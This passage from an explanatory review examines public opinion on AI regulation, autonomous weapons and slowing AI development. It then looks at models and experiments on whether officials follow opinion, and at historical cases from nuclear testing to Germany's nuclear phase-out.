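The gap between safety and innovation proposals is best read as a measure of how much a proposal's objective mattered relative to its other features, and it mattered about four times as much as either of them. The 56 percent figure is not the share of people who prefer safety, because someone who cares about safety may still choose an innovation proposal for its other features. Some pairs may also have shared an objective, and a choice between two safety proposals does not show whether someone prefers safety. If the researchers drew each proposal's objective independently, half of the pairs would have shared one, and people would have chosen the safety proposal in about 62 percent of the rest. The gap is also an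 average, so it could come from a few people who care a great deal or from many who care a little.

People's preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in work, policing and war. Their views on who should be in charge depended more on the use. They had no clear preference between government and companies for AI at work, but preferred government for policing and war. They also preferred international rules to national ones, most clearly for military AI. Putting safety first in both civilian and military rules would therefore be close to average opinion, but giving companies the same role in both would not.

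The questionnaire may partly explain the uniform result. Respondents judged the same features for three topics in a row, and someone who had already decided to choose the safer proposal may have kept doing so. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the order of the topics so that no topic always came first, but respondents could still repeat their earlier choices. "Safety" is also ambiguous in war, since one respondent may take it to mean protection from a malfunctioning weapon and another protection from the enemy.

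The differences between countries were larger than those between topics. Britons, Germans and Americans had the strongest preference for safety, Indians had a modest one, and the Chinese result was too uncertain to distinguish from no preference. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference between the two, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this difference to China and the United States being the two dominant AI powers. That is plausible, but seven countries are too few to test it, and an experiment is not possible.

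People who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. But the researchers randomised only the proposals, not how risky people thought AI was, so this difference is a correlation, like those in the nine-country survey.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision at the time. Campaigners for a ban often claim that the public supports it. The claim has some legal importance because the law of war appeals to the "public conscience" on matters that no treaty covers.

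In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. Those who were not sure leaned toward caution, she wrote in *How not to measure the public conscience*, a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva.

Carpenter wrote the post to criticise an experiment in which Michael Horowitz asked a version of her question with added details about the circumstances. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a reply on the same blog, calls her survey the starting point for his work. He had found that opposition weakened when the autonomous weapon offered more military advantage than the alternatives. One advantage is that a machine can face danger in place of a soldier, so mentioning soldiers' lives in the question would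 probably weaken opposition too. Horowitz also told a student newspaper that people's moral qualms "go away" when they heard that adversaries were already developing and using the technology (The Colgate Maroon-News, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

Carpenter and Horowitz measured different things. A survey without a scenario better shows what people think is right in general, which seems closer to the meaning of "public conscience", while a survey with one better shows what people would tolerate in a war. A scenario can also bias the answers, as a pollster's wording can. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the report of a cross-national experiment, points out that most earlier experiments used only American respondents and often described the targets as "terrorists", which may have inflated approval.

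More recent work also links support to outside threats. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans to test whether this link still held now that AI is more familiar. Jungherr and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people who perceive competition from adversaries are more supportive of autonomous weapons, and use it to defend their security-dilemma explanation.

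Americans are more likely to support developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons if other countries do so first. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39 percent supported developing them and 48 percent opposed it in Gallup's 2025 survey. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations had developed the weapons first, 53 percent were in favour and 32 percent against. That 32 percent is a reasonable estimate of the share who would oppose the weapons whatever other countries did. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on American competitiveness in AI, but the first question shows no sign of favouring the weapons.

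Americans are much more united on a ban that would apply to everyone. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, describes a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. The organisers gave respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had checked. They then asked whether the United States should work toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and an international agency to enforce it. Seventy-four percent said yes, down from 81 percent in 2024, with almost no difference between the parties. Majorities of 60 to 64 percent had found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies an advantage, but even more respondents found the arguments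 in favour convincing.

These results can be consistent with one another. Suppose a woman would most like nobody to have autonomous weapons, would accept both her country and its rivals having them, and would hate for only the rivals to have them. She will support a treaty, oppose her country building the weapons first, and support building them once others have them. Her answer changes with what she believes about the rivals, even though her values stay the same. Many Americans are pessimistic about rivals. In the Gallup survey, 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

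### Caution and the race with China

Americans also think about rivals, usually China, when pollsters ask how fast AI companies should develop their systems. In a December 2025 Fox News poll (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option mentioned managing risks to the United States but did not mention falling behind, so voters could choose it while assuming that the country would keep its lead.

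Other polls have explicitly raised the risk of falling behind in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Opinion was more evenly divided in the Politico poll, which the London firm Public First conducted online among 2,064 adults on September 13–15, 2026. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Stricter rules are a smaller sacrifice than a slowdown, which may explain much of the difference.

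The Politico poll also asked about a pause with less emphasis on its drawbacks. Forty-eight percent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 percent favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The 63 percent combines 26 percent who saw only a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity with 37 percent who saw a significant risk or thought it almost certain. That 37 percent is close to the roughly one-third who take extinction very seriously in other polls. The interviews began a day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a call to slow AI development, which may have raised both support for a pause and concern about extinction.

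Quinnipiac's respondents seemed more supportive of restraint. In its September poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed them. Thirty percent said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. The question about standards mentioned slower development but not who would gain from it. People may accept a delay more readily than a Chinese lead, even when the delay would cause that lead.

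The published figures do not establish Goddard's headline claim that fears about China "drive" the division between the parties, though it may be true. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results by how people voted in 2024. On the right, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted to continue, while on the left the figures were 58 and 28 percent. People on the right were also less afraid, with about 61 percent seeing at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 72 percent on the left. The gap in support for a pause was 14 points and the gap in fear was 11, so much of the disagreement could come from different views of the danger rather than of China. People on the right may also have been following President Trump, who opposes slowing down. To find out whether China matters in its own right, a pollster could mention it to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves.

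The AP-NORC poll of late September asked about competing with China on AI without posing a trade-off. Slightly under half of adults said this should be a highly important aim of government AI policy, according to the Los Angeles Times, even though respondents could give every aim that rating. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so. Far more adults rated keeping AI under human control as highly important.

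Some of the answers rest on the assumption that the United States leads in AI, which not everyone shares. Seth (2026), in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, reports a Pew survey in which more than a third of Americans considered China the leader. For them, a question about giving up the lead makes little sense. They might want to go faster to catch up, or might see less to lose by slowing down.

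The trade-offs in these polls also involve action by the United States alone. Since three-quarters of Americans favour a treaty on autonomous weapons and far fewer oppose building them once rivals have them, there is reason to expect more support for a slowdown that also bound China. A pollster could test this by asking half of the respondents about a slowdown by the United States alone and the other half about one that both countries had agreed to and could verify.

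## Whether officials follow public opinion: models, statistics and experiments

Most Americans want more regulation of AI and a treaty on autonomous weapons, but these views affect policy only when officials act on them. Political scientists have studied when officials do so, mostly on budgets and other familiar issues, which have much better records than new technologies do.

### How opinion reaches officials

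Elections are the most obvious way for public opinion to affect policy. Voters can replace a politician who ignored them with one who agrees with them, but only if enough of them care about the issue when they vote.

Officials can also respond before an election by anticipating what voters will think. A senator who expects attack adverts after a chemical spill may vote for stricter rules now, even if no voter has mentioned the subject to her. Her vote depends on her estimate of public opinion, which may be wrong.

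Organised groups bring the views of their members or donors to officials, and can reward or punish those officials. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (March 2026) reported that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, were spending record amounts against state candidates who backed tougher AI rules. Meanwhile, Democratic state lawmakers were sharing bill language and notes on the industry's lobbying in a private chat on the messaging app Signal.

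The hardest influence to detect is a permissive consensus, because a government that never tests the public's limits leaves no record of them.

### The thermostatic model

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a household thermostat, which calls for heat when the room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. The public likewise asks for more of a policy when it has less than it wants, and asks less insistently as the government provides it. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, write this as:

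R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the public's wish for more policy, or for less if R is negative. The model does not require people to have an exact level in mind. Some people want more policy than others, and the person in the middle represents the public.

A second equation describes the government:

change in P = a constant + β × last year's R + other influences, such as the party in power + chance

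If β is greater than zero, policy follows opinion. Soroka and Wlezien use the previous year's R because governments make most budget decisions in the year before they spend the money.

Suppose a country employs 60 inspectors to check AI companies, and the public would prefer 100. Each year the government closes half the gap between the actual and preferred numbers, so β is 0.5, and nothing else affects its decisions. Just before the third year, an accident raises the preferred number to 120.

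| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors the public prefers (P*) | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Actual inspectors (P) | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Wish for more (R) | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Inspectors added for the next year | 20 | 10 | 15 |

The public's wish for more halves in the second year because the government has hired people, although the public's preference has not changed. It rises in the third year, despite further hiring, because of the accident. A poll that asks whether the government is doing too little measures R, so it cannot separate these causes. When 68 percent of Americans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, they were comparing what they wanted with what they thought they had. If that share falls, Americans may have come to want less regulation, or the government may have regulated AI more.

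Soroka and Wlezien also show how to add salience to the model by multiplying R by a number between 0 and 1. The example above assumed full salience. If salience were only 0.1, the government would add two inspectors after the first year instead of 20. It would have about 67 at the start of the fourth year, compared with 105 in the table, and the public's wish for more would be much stronger than with full salience. The model therefore predicts a large and lasting majority for more regulation when people hold a view but few make it a priority.

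Wlezien tested the public's half of the model on American spending. Since 1973, pollsters have regularly asked Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, health, education and other programmes. He subtracted the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little" and compared changes in this balance with changes in the money Congress had approved. Pollsters don't ask people how much spending they want, so for defence he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. When Congress approved more money for defence, the public's wish for more fell.

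In Soroka and Wlezien's later figures, a rise of $10 billion in American defence spending, or about 3.3 percent, lowered the balance of opinion by 2.1 points. In Britain, where the budget was far smaller, a rise of £1 billion at 1987 prices lowered it by about 15 points. The estimates use only 26 years of American data and 18 years of British data, and some gaps were filled by interpolation.

These results show that the public notices what governments spend. Whether governments follow the public is a separate question. Soroka and Wlezien find that the strength of this link differs between countries and policy areas. They also warn that a positive β does not prove that politicians respond to voters, since both may be responding to something else.

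The model may fit new technologies poorly. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, argue that it describes issues on which the parties disagree, and that opinion on nonpartisan issues follows a different pattern. Americans of both parties gave nearly the same answers about a treaty on autonomous weapons, which suggests this issue is nonpartisan. The model also depends on the public knowing what the government has done. A budget gives one figure a year, while AI policy consists of export lists, state laws and voluntary agreements. Soroka and Wlezien expect people to respond less to policy in federal systems, where several governments act at once and policy is harder to follow. That may partly explain why a third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether Washington or the states should take the lead on AI.

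### Statistics across many issues

Other researchers compare polls with policy on hundreds of issues at a time. Page and Shapiro (*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, 1983) identified 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked what happened to policy afterwards. Where policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion in about two-thirds of cases. Chance alone would have produced a match in about half of them, so the link is real but moderate. Policy matched opinion more often when the shift in opinion was large and the issue was salient.

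Agreement between public opinion and policy does not show whose opinion mattered. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) used 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to national policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, to estimate how much average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each influenced whether a change happened within four years. It found that affluent citizens and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none.

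The main difficulty is that affluent and average Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of them. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle class on 47 percent. With so few cases, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

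In a reply on the Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page stood by their central finding, restating it as a claim that less well-off Americans have essentially no influence over what their government does. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A bus driver may get the law she wants because surgeons and bankers want it too, without having influenced anyone. The distinction would matter to her on any question about AI where her interests differed from theirs, and the data on past disagreements are too sparse to predict who would win. The argument over methods also continues, most recently in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026), which concerns research on responsiveness.

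Another problem is that pollsters tend to ask about subjects already in the news. Studies that begin with polls may therefore contain too many salient issues, on which officials have most reason to listen to the public. *Democracy's Denominator* instead starts with hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and then looks for matching opinion data. This approach suits emerging technologies better, since governments made many early decisions about nanotechnology on which nobody had polled the public.

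### Experiments on politicians and officials

In the summer of 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about spending proposals that the governor had put to a special session of the state legislature. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. Because the choice was random, this is strong evidence that the information changed votes.

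Butler and Nickerson's experiment covered only one session of a legislature with 112 members. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data and estimated that legislators had shared the survey results with one another, which would have made the total effect nearly twice as large. Coppock (2016) then reported a coding error that had treated all the legislators as equally close to one another in ideology. After correcting it, he no longer found enough evidence to conclude that the survey results had spread. The correction did not affect Butler and Nickerson's own result.

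The legislators seem to have been willing to follow their constituents but unsure what those constituents wanted. The survey was unusually useful because it covered their own districts and a vote they were about to cast. Most polls about AI are national and ask about general principles, so a state legislator could learn much less from them.

*Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether public opinion could affect a decision to use nuclear weapons. The study surveyed 103 members of the UK parliament and, through an online survey platform, 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy roles. Participants imagined being their country's national security adviser and read secret memos about fictional crises. In one, Iran had killed about 4,700 troops from the adviser's country with missiles and nerve agents, after that country's leader had publicly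 threatened a nuclear response. Participants then considered a nuclear strike, which was more likely to destroy Iran's chemical weapons, and a conventional one, which would do less collateral damage.

The memo also described an opinion poll. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81 percent opposed it. In another crisis, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons on Indian troops. The poll for that crisis was of Indian citizens, and participants estimated what India's prime minister would prefer. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought each response likely, first when the poll showed opposition and then when it showed support.

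| | Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Expect own leader to prefer one | Expect India's leader to prefer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | 34 → 57 | 48 → 67 | 61 → 82 |
| UK officials | 26 → 42 | 37 → 59 | 58 → 83 |
| UK parliamentarians | 19 → 35 | 23 → 36 | 64 → 77 |

Among officials, all of these differences were statistically significant. Among parliamentarians, the difference in advice on Iran narrowly missed significance, probably because there were so few of them, and the difference in expectations of their own prime minister was far from significant. In another scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public support raised willingness to advise a nuclear strike by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was significant only among British officials. Smetana and colleagues suggest that public opinion may matter less once an enemy has broken the taboo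 on nuclear use.

Smetana and colleagues cite earlier experiments on military force that found effects of similar size. Support rose by 16 points among members of Israel's parliament for strikes on Lebanon, by 19 points among British parliamentarians for patrols in the South China Sea, and by 15 points among US military officers for an operation in Somalia.

These effects are substantial, but so was the difference between the polls. Public support for a strike on Iran was at most 19 percent in one case and 81 percent in the other, while the share of officials and parliamentarians advising a strike rose by 16 to 23 points, about a quarter to a third of the difference in public support. If the effect were proportional, which the experiment did not test, a more realistic 10-point change in public opinion would sway about three officials in a hundred.

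The scenario also made an effect of public opinion more likely. Smetana and colleagues expect opinion to matter more when a leader has already made a public threat, because voters may punish a leader who backs down. Participants only imagined the job, whereas a real adviser would also hear from generals and allies and would have to live with the result.

Officials who resist public opinion themselves may still act on the belief that others will follow it. An adviser who expects the president to follow polls favoring a nuclear strike might start building a coalition against it. Foreign governments may make the same assumption, so public support for nuclear use could make a country's threats more credible even if its own leaders ignore the polls.

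In an experiment on what gets legislators' attention on AI policy, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Legislators' engagement was 34 percent higher for stories and 28 percent higher for expert information than for the control emails. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

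According to the researchers' own account, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition, whatever the legislator's party. Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed AI laws or if their legislature was well staffed.

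The experiment measured clicks and webinar attendance, so it shows what made legislators curious in late 2021, before most of them had used a chatbot, but not how they voted. It is weak evidence that legislators follow public opinion on AI, because the emails did not tell them what their voters thought. Here it mainly shows that a campaign group with a mailing list could reach legislators cheaply while few voters were paying attention.

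### When politicians misjudge voters

The New Mexico result suggests that politicians often do not know what their constituents want, and surveys of politicians confirm this. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 American state politicians to estimate opinion in their own districts on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more than Democrats. One likely reason is that Republican voters contacted legislators more often, so legislators may have mistaken the views of the people who contacted them for those of the whole district.

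In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) found similar errors among senior congressional staff. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate. Neither study covered AI, but if the pattern holds, a legislator who hears about AI mainly from companies will underestimate her voters' support for regulation.

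Politicians can also think the public feels more strongly than it does. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear energy, argues that American elites have consistently overestimated how much the public knows and cares about it. Most people think about it only when a pollster asks, and few hold strong views. An official who does not know this might reject a reactor for fear of a backlash that would never come. She would appear to be following public opinion, even though few people had a strong opinion on the matter.

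### Weak opinion and security policy

Several of these findings suggest that officials have more freedom to act on a technology few people think about. Low salience slows the response in the thermostatic model, and Page and Shapiro found a weaker match between opinion and policy on less salient issues. The political scientist William Gormley used the term "board room politics" for complex, low-salience subjects, on which officials and industry specialists decide with little involvement from citizens.

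Leaders can also shape weakly held opinions. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler had state legislators send letters to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue. The letters moved constituents toward the legislator's position. If a government announces a rule on nanotechnology and a poll a month later finds that the public approves, the announcement itself may have produced that approval.

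Officials may respond to public attention to AI even though few voters make it a priority. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million Twitter posts about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress. In weeks when public posting was one standard deviation above normal, members of Congress posted about 22 percent more about AI than their average. Their posts had almost no influence on the public's.

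Schiff counted people who used the hashtag #AI as the public, and many of them were probably enthusiasts or businesses. A news event could also have prompted both these users and officials to post. Schiff therefore treats the link as suggestive. He also cites research on 100 policy topics that found the general public did not lead Congress's priorities.

The link also depended on the subject. It was about as strong for discussion of AI's economic promise, weaker and statistically unclear for ethics, and close to zero for competition with other countries. Schiff suggests that Congress may look only to experts on military and geopolitical questions.

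This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which polls swayed officials even on nuclear strikes, but those officials were shown a clear poll, and no such poll exists on most military questions about AI. Researchers also have much less evidence on security than on domestic policy. Decisions to use force are rare and often secret, so most direct evidence comes from imaginary crises.

Defence budgets are the exception because there are decades of annual figures and polls on them, but they are a poor guide to how public opinion affects decisions about particular weapons. Voters can learn from the news that military spending has risen by 3 percent and decide that this is enough. They are much less likely to learn that a targeting system no longer requires a soldier's approval, and their opinions cannot adjust to a change they don't know about.

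## Historical cases: nuclear technology, genetic engineering and nanotechnology

Histories of actual decisions, unlike imaginary crises, can show how officials behaved when a real technology arrived. In most of the cases below, historians still disagree about whether public opinion explains the policy that followed.

### Atoms for Peace

On December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers donate uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency for use in farming, medicine and above all electricity generation. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* treats the speech as propaganda meant to draw attention away from a growing arsenal. Less than six weeks earlier, the government had approved a policy of regarding nuclear weapons as munitions like any other, and the American stockpile grew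 from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. Eisenhower's aides suggested donating an amount that the United States could spare and the Soviet Union would struggle to match.

Krige also links the campaign to a scandal over Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test whose radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Both the test and the remark date from 1954 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*), not from the spring of 1953, as Krige states. The outcry over Bravo therefore came after the speech and cannot have prompted it, though it may explain why the government went on promoting the peaceful atom so hard.

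The idea also predated Eisenhower. *A Thousand Years into One* traces it to Democrats who called for a worldwide atomic Marshall Plan after President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, and argues that talk of the peaceful atom made it politically easier to build bigger weapons. According to Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power*, Eisenhower's government had no real peaceful programme when it launched its campaign, and worked with Walt Disney to present the atom as a "friend". The Eisenhower Library, by contrast, credits him with bringing the control of nuclear science before the public.

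After Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, the Atomic Energy Act of August 1954 opened reactor technology to private companies, and by February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 secret technical reports and fully declassified about a third of them. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both the weapons and the reactor programmes, had sent draft bills to the budget office three weeks before the speech, and companies such as General Electric were reluctant to invest without financial guarantees. Officials had chosen the policy without any public demand for reactors, and they wanted the public at home and abroad to approve of it.

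It is harder to say whether the campaign worked. The Breakthrough Institute holds that nuclear energy was popular in its first decades, which is consistent with the campaign having worked, but people may have liked cheap power even without Disney's promotion. At best, the campaign only partly separated the image of nuclear energy from that of the bomb, since Baron and Herzog found in 2020 that attitudes to reactors and to the bomb still influenced each other.

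### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Their fallout travelled far beyond the test sites. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that it harmed anyone, while its own studies were raising doubts about radioactive strontium in food. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

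The usual explanation is that frightened citizens forced their leaders to act. *From Activism to Apathy* describes a "full-blown fallout scare" in the United States. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* credits the protest movement and quotes Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, who conceded that resisting the pressure for arms limitation would mean losing allies and much of the American public.

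Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, checked this story against 42 national polls and found that it misdescribed American opinion. People treated stopping tests unilaterally and stopping them by agreement with the Soviet Union as separate questions. Between 1946 and 1963, an average of 60 percent said the United States should continue testing and 28 percent said it should not. In April 1954, weeks after the *Lucky Dragon* was hit by fallout, 71 percent wanted the hydrogen bomb tests to proceed. But about 70 percent favoured signing an agreement under which the Soviet Union would stop testing too. Officials and scholars put both kinds of question on one graph, which made fairly steady opinion appear to swing wildly.

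The share of Americans with fairly detailed knowledge of fallout rose from 17 percent in 1955 to 56 percent in 1961, the largest gain Graham found on any nuclear issue. Support for nuclear testing hardly changed over the same period, so ignorance doesn't explain it. Testing was also less salient than the fallout scare suggests. When pollsters asked an open-ended question about the most important problem, between 1 and 5 percent of people mentioned nuclear testing.

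*Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) found that 73 percent of Americans favoured a test-ban agreement just before the final negotiations, though 26 percent attached conditions such as inspections. Only one in ten gave less fallout as the reason for their support. Eighty-two percent also approved of Kennedy's 1961 decision to resume testing after the Soviets did. Most of the public supported an agreement before it was signed, although the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes Kennedy winning over "a fearful public" afterwards.

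Kennedy seems not to have known how strongly the public supported a test-ban treaty. Campaigners had helped to hide that support by spending years arguing for an American halt to testing, which most people opposed. Graham concludes that Kennedy learned how strong the support was only after he had decided to settle for a limited ban. Graham overstates the point when he writes that Harris and other pollsters began to ask the revealing questions after negotiators had initialled the treaty in late July 1963. Harris published his figures on July 8, a week before the talks opened in Moscow. Graham's conclusion still holds, however, because Kennedy had shifted to a limited ban in 1962.

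Better polling alone would probably not have produced a complete test ban. Several of Kennedy's advisers believed that he came to regret not negotiating one, but the two sides could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet soil and might have accepted five or six, while Moscow offered two or three and later none. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted to keep testing, and a private count of senators in May 1963 put a complete ban ten votes short of ratification. Knowledge of the polls might have changed some of those votes, but it would not have changed the Soviet position on inspections.

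Opinion outside the United States probably mattered more to the negotiations. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which embarrassed Washington, and later that year Eisenhower agreed to a moratorium that Americans only weakly supported. Graham cites scholars who attribute the State Department's change of mind to foreign opinion. Burr and Montford list world opinion and pressure from allies among the concerns behind the American position, along with the Soviet programme and the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s and hoped that a treaty would isolate China.

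American opinion had its clearest effect on the Senate vote. Polls published after the signing showed large majorities for the treaty. Senators who had fought Kennedy on other weapons issues then saw nothing to gain from opposing him on this one, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Graham concludes from this and three other arms control cases that presidents can defy a majority of 50 to 59 percent, that support of 60 to 69 percent can overcome powerful officials, and that opponents give up when support exceeds 70 percent. He derived these thresholds from the same four cases they explain, so they are a hypothesis to test on others. They also leave out how much voters care about an issue, and senators may worry much less about a 70 percent majority if the issue doesn't affect how people vote.

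The treaty removed the harm people could see, but the arms race continued. Underground testing became routine, and an essay in The New York Review of Books calls this a "bonanza" for the military, which used the tests to perfect missiles carrying several warheads.

### Reactor accidents and the German exit

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many people blame the accident for the long decline of American nuclear power. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident turned opinion against nuclear power and halted the growth of the reactor fleet. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 percent of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry already had serious economic problems.

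The industry was already in trouble before the accident, since 40 percent of the cancellations came before it. The accident may still have contributed to the other 60 percent, but nobody knows how many of those plants would have survived without it. Rising costs could have ended them, and so could the stricter safety rules that followed the accident, which also raised costs. Public fear may therefore have led to cancellations through regulation and higher costs, which makes its effect difficult to separate from that of economics.

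Germany's nuclear phase-out seems to be a case of public opinion forcing a government to change policy. In October 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the lives of Germany's nuclear plants, reversing an earlier decision to phase them out. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and several reactors melted down. Merkel suspended the extension three days later, according to DW. World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state* reports that on March 15 she announced a three-month moratorium and the closure of the oldest plants. At the end of the month her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed since 1953, and the Greens doubled their share of the vote there. That summer parliament voted to end nuclear power by 2022.

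The moratorium came before the defeat, so Merkel could not have been reacting to it, though she may have been trying to prevent it. According to PRI (2011), a newspaper obtained the minutes of a private meeting at which her economy minister told business leaders that the moratorium was a political ploy. Merkel said that events in Japan had changed her view of nuclear energy, and she blamed the debate about Fukushima for the defeat. Green Left, an activist newspaper with no reason to play down the nuclear issue, also cites an unpopular railway project in Stuttgart and the violent policing of protests against it as factors.

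Meyer and Schoen (2017), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, analysed several surveys from the period of the German government's reversal on nuclear power after Fukushima. They expected the reversal to spare the governing parties losses but win them no new votes, since voters who cared about closing reactors could already vote for the Greens. Their data show that voters, especially the government's own supporters, became more sceptical of nuclear power after the disaster. A government whose supporters are turning against its policy has good reason to change it, even if the change wins no new votes.

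But Fukushima cannot be the whole explanation, because Germans had turned against nuclear power long before. In a January 2007 poll reported by the University of Texas (2014), 47 percent supported the phase-out that the Social Democrats and Greens had proposed, 31 percent wanted a slower one, and only 17 percent wanted to cancel it. The 2010 extension went against public opinion, and the accident made it politically too difficult to defend. Protesters had also won victories over state governments at Wyhl and Gorleben in the 1970s, and according to Inside Story, Three Mile Island helped the new Green party to its first successes in 1979. Britain and France kept their reactors after Fukushima, but Germany had a party that existed largely to close reactors and could take votes from rivals that hesitated.

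Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power proved hard to undo. Energy companies sued and settled for about €2.4 billion, and the country closed its last reactor in 2023, just as public opinion was beginning to turn in favour of nuclear power, according to the Bertelsmann Foundation.

### The American recovery

American public opinion has been moving toward nuclear power for years. Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) found 77 percent in favour and 23 percent opposed in May 2026, equal to the highest level since the series began in 1983. Whether support is at a record depends on the question and the pollster. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) found 61 percent in favour, one point below the 2010 peak. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 46 percent wanted the country to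 put more emphasis on nuclear energy in March 2026, the most since Gallup began asking in 2013.

| Question | Latest result | Earlier readings |
|---|---|---|
| Favour nuclear energy (Bisconti) | 77% (2026) | About half in 1983 |
| Favour nuclear energy (Gallup) | 61% (2025) | 62% in 2010 |
| Want more emphasis on it (Gallup) | 46% (2026) | 39% in 2021 |
| Favour a plant in their area (Gallup) | 45% (2026) | 34% in 2001 |

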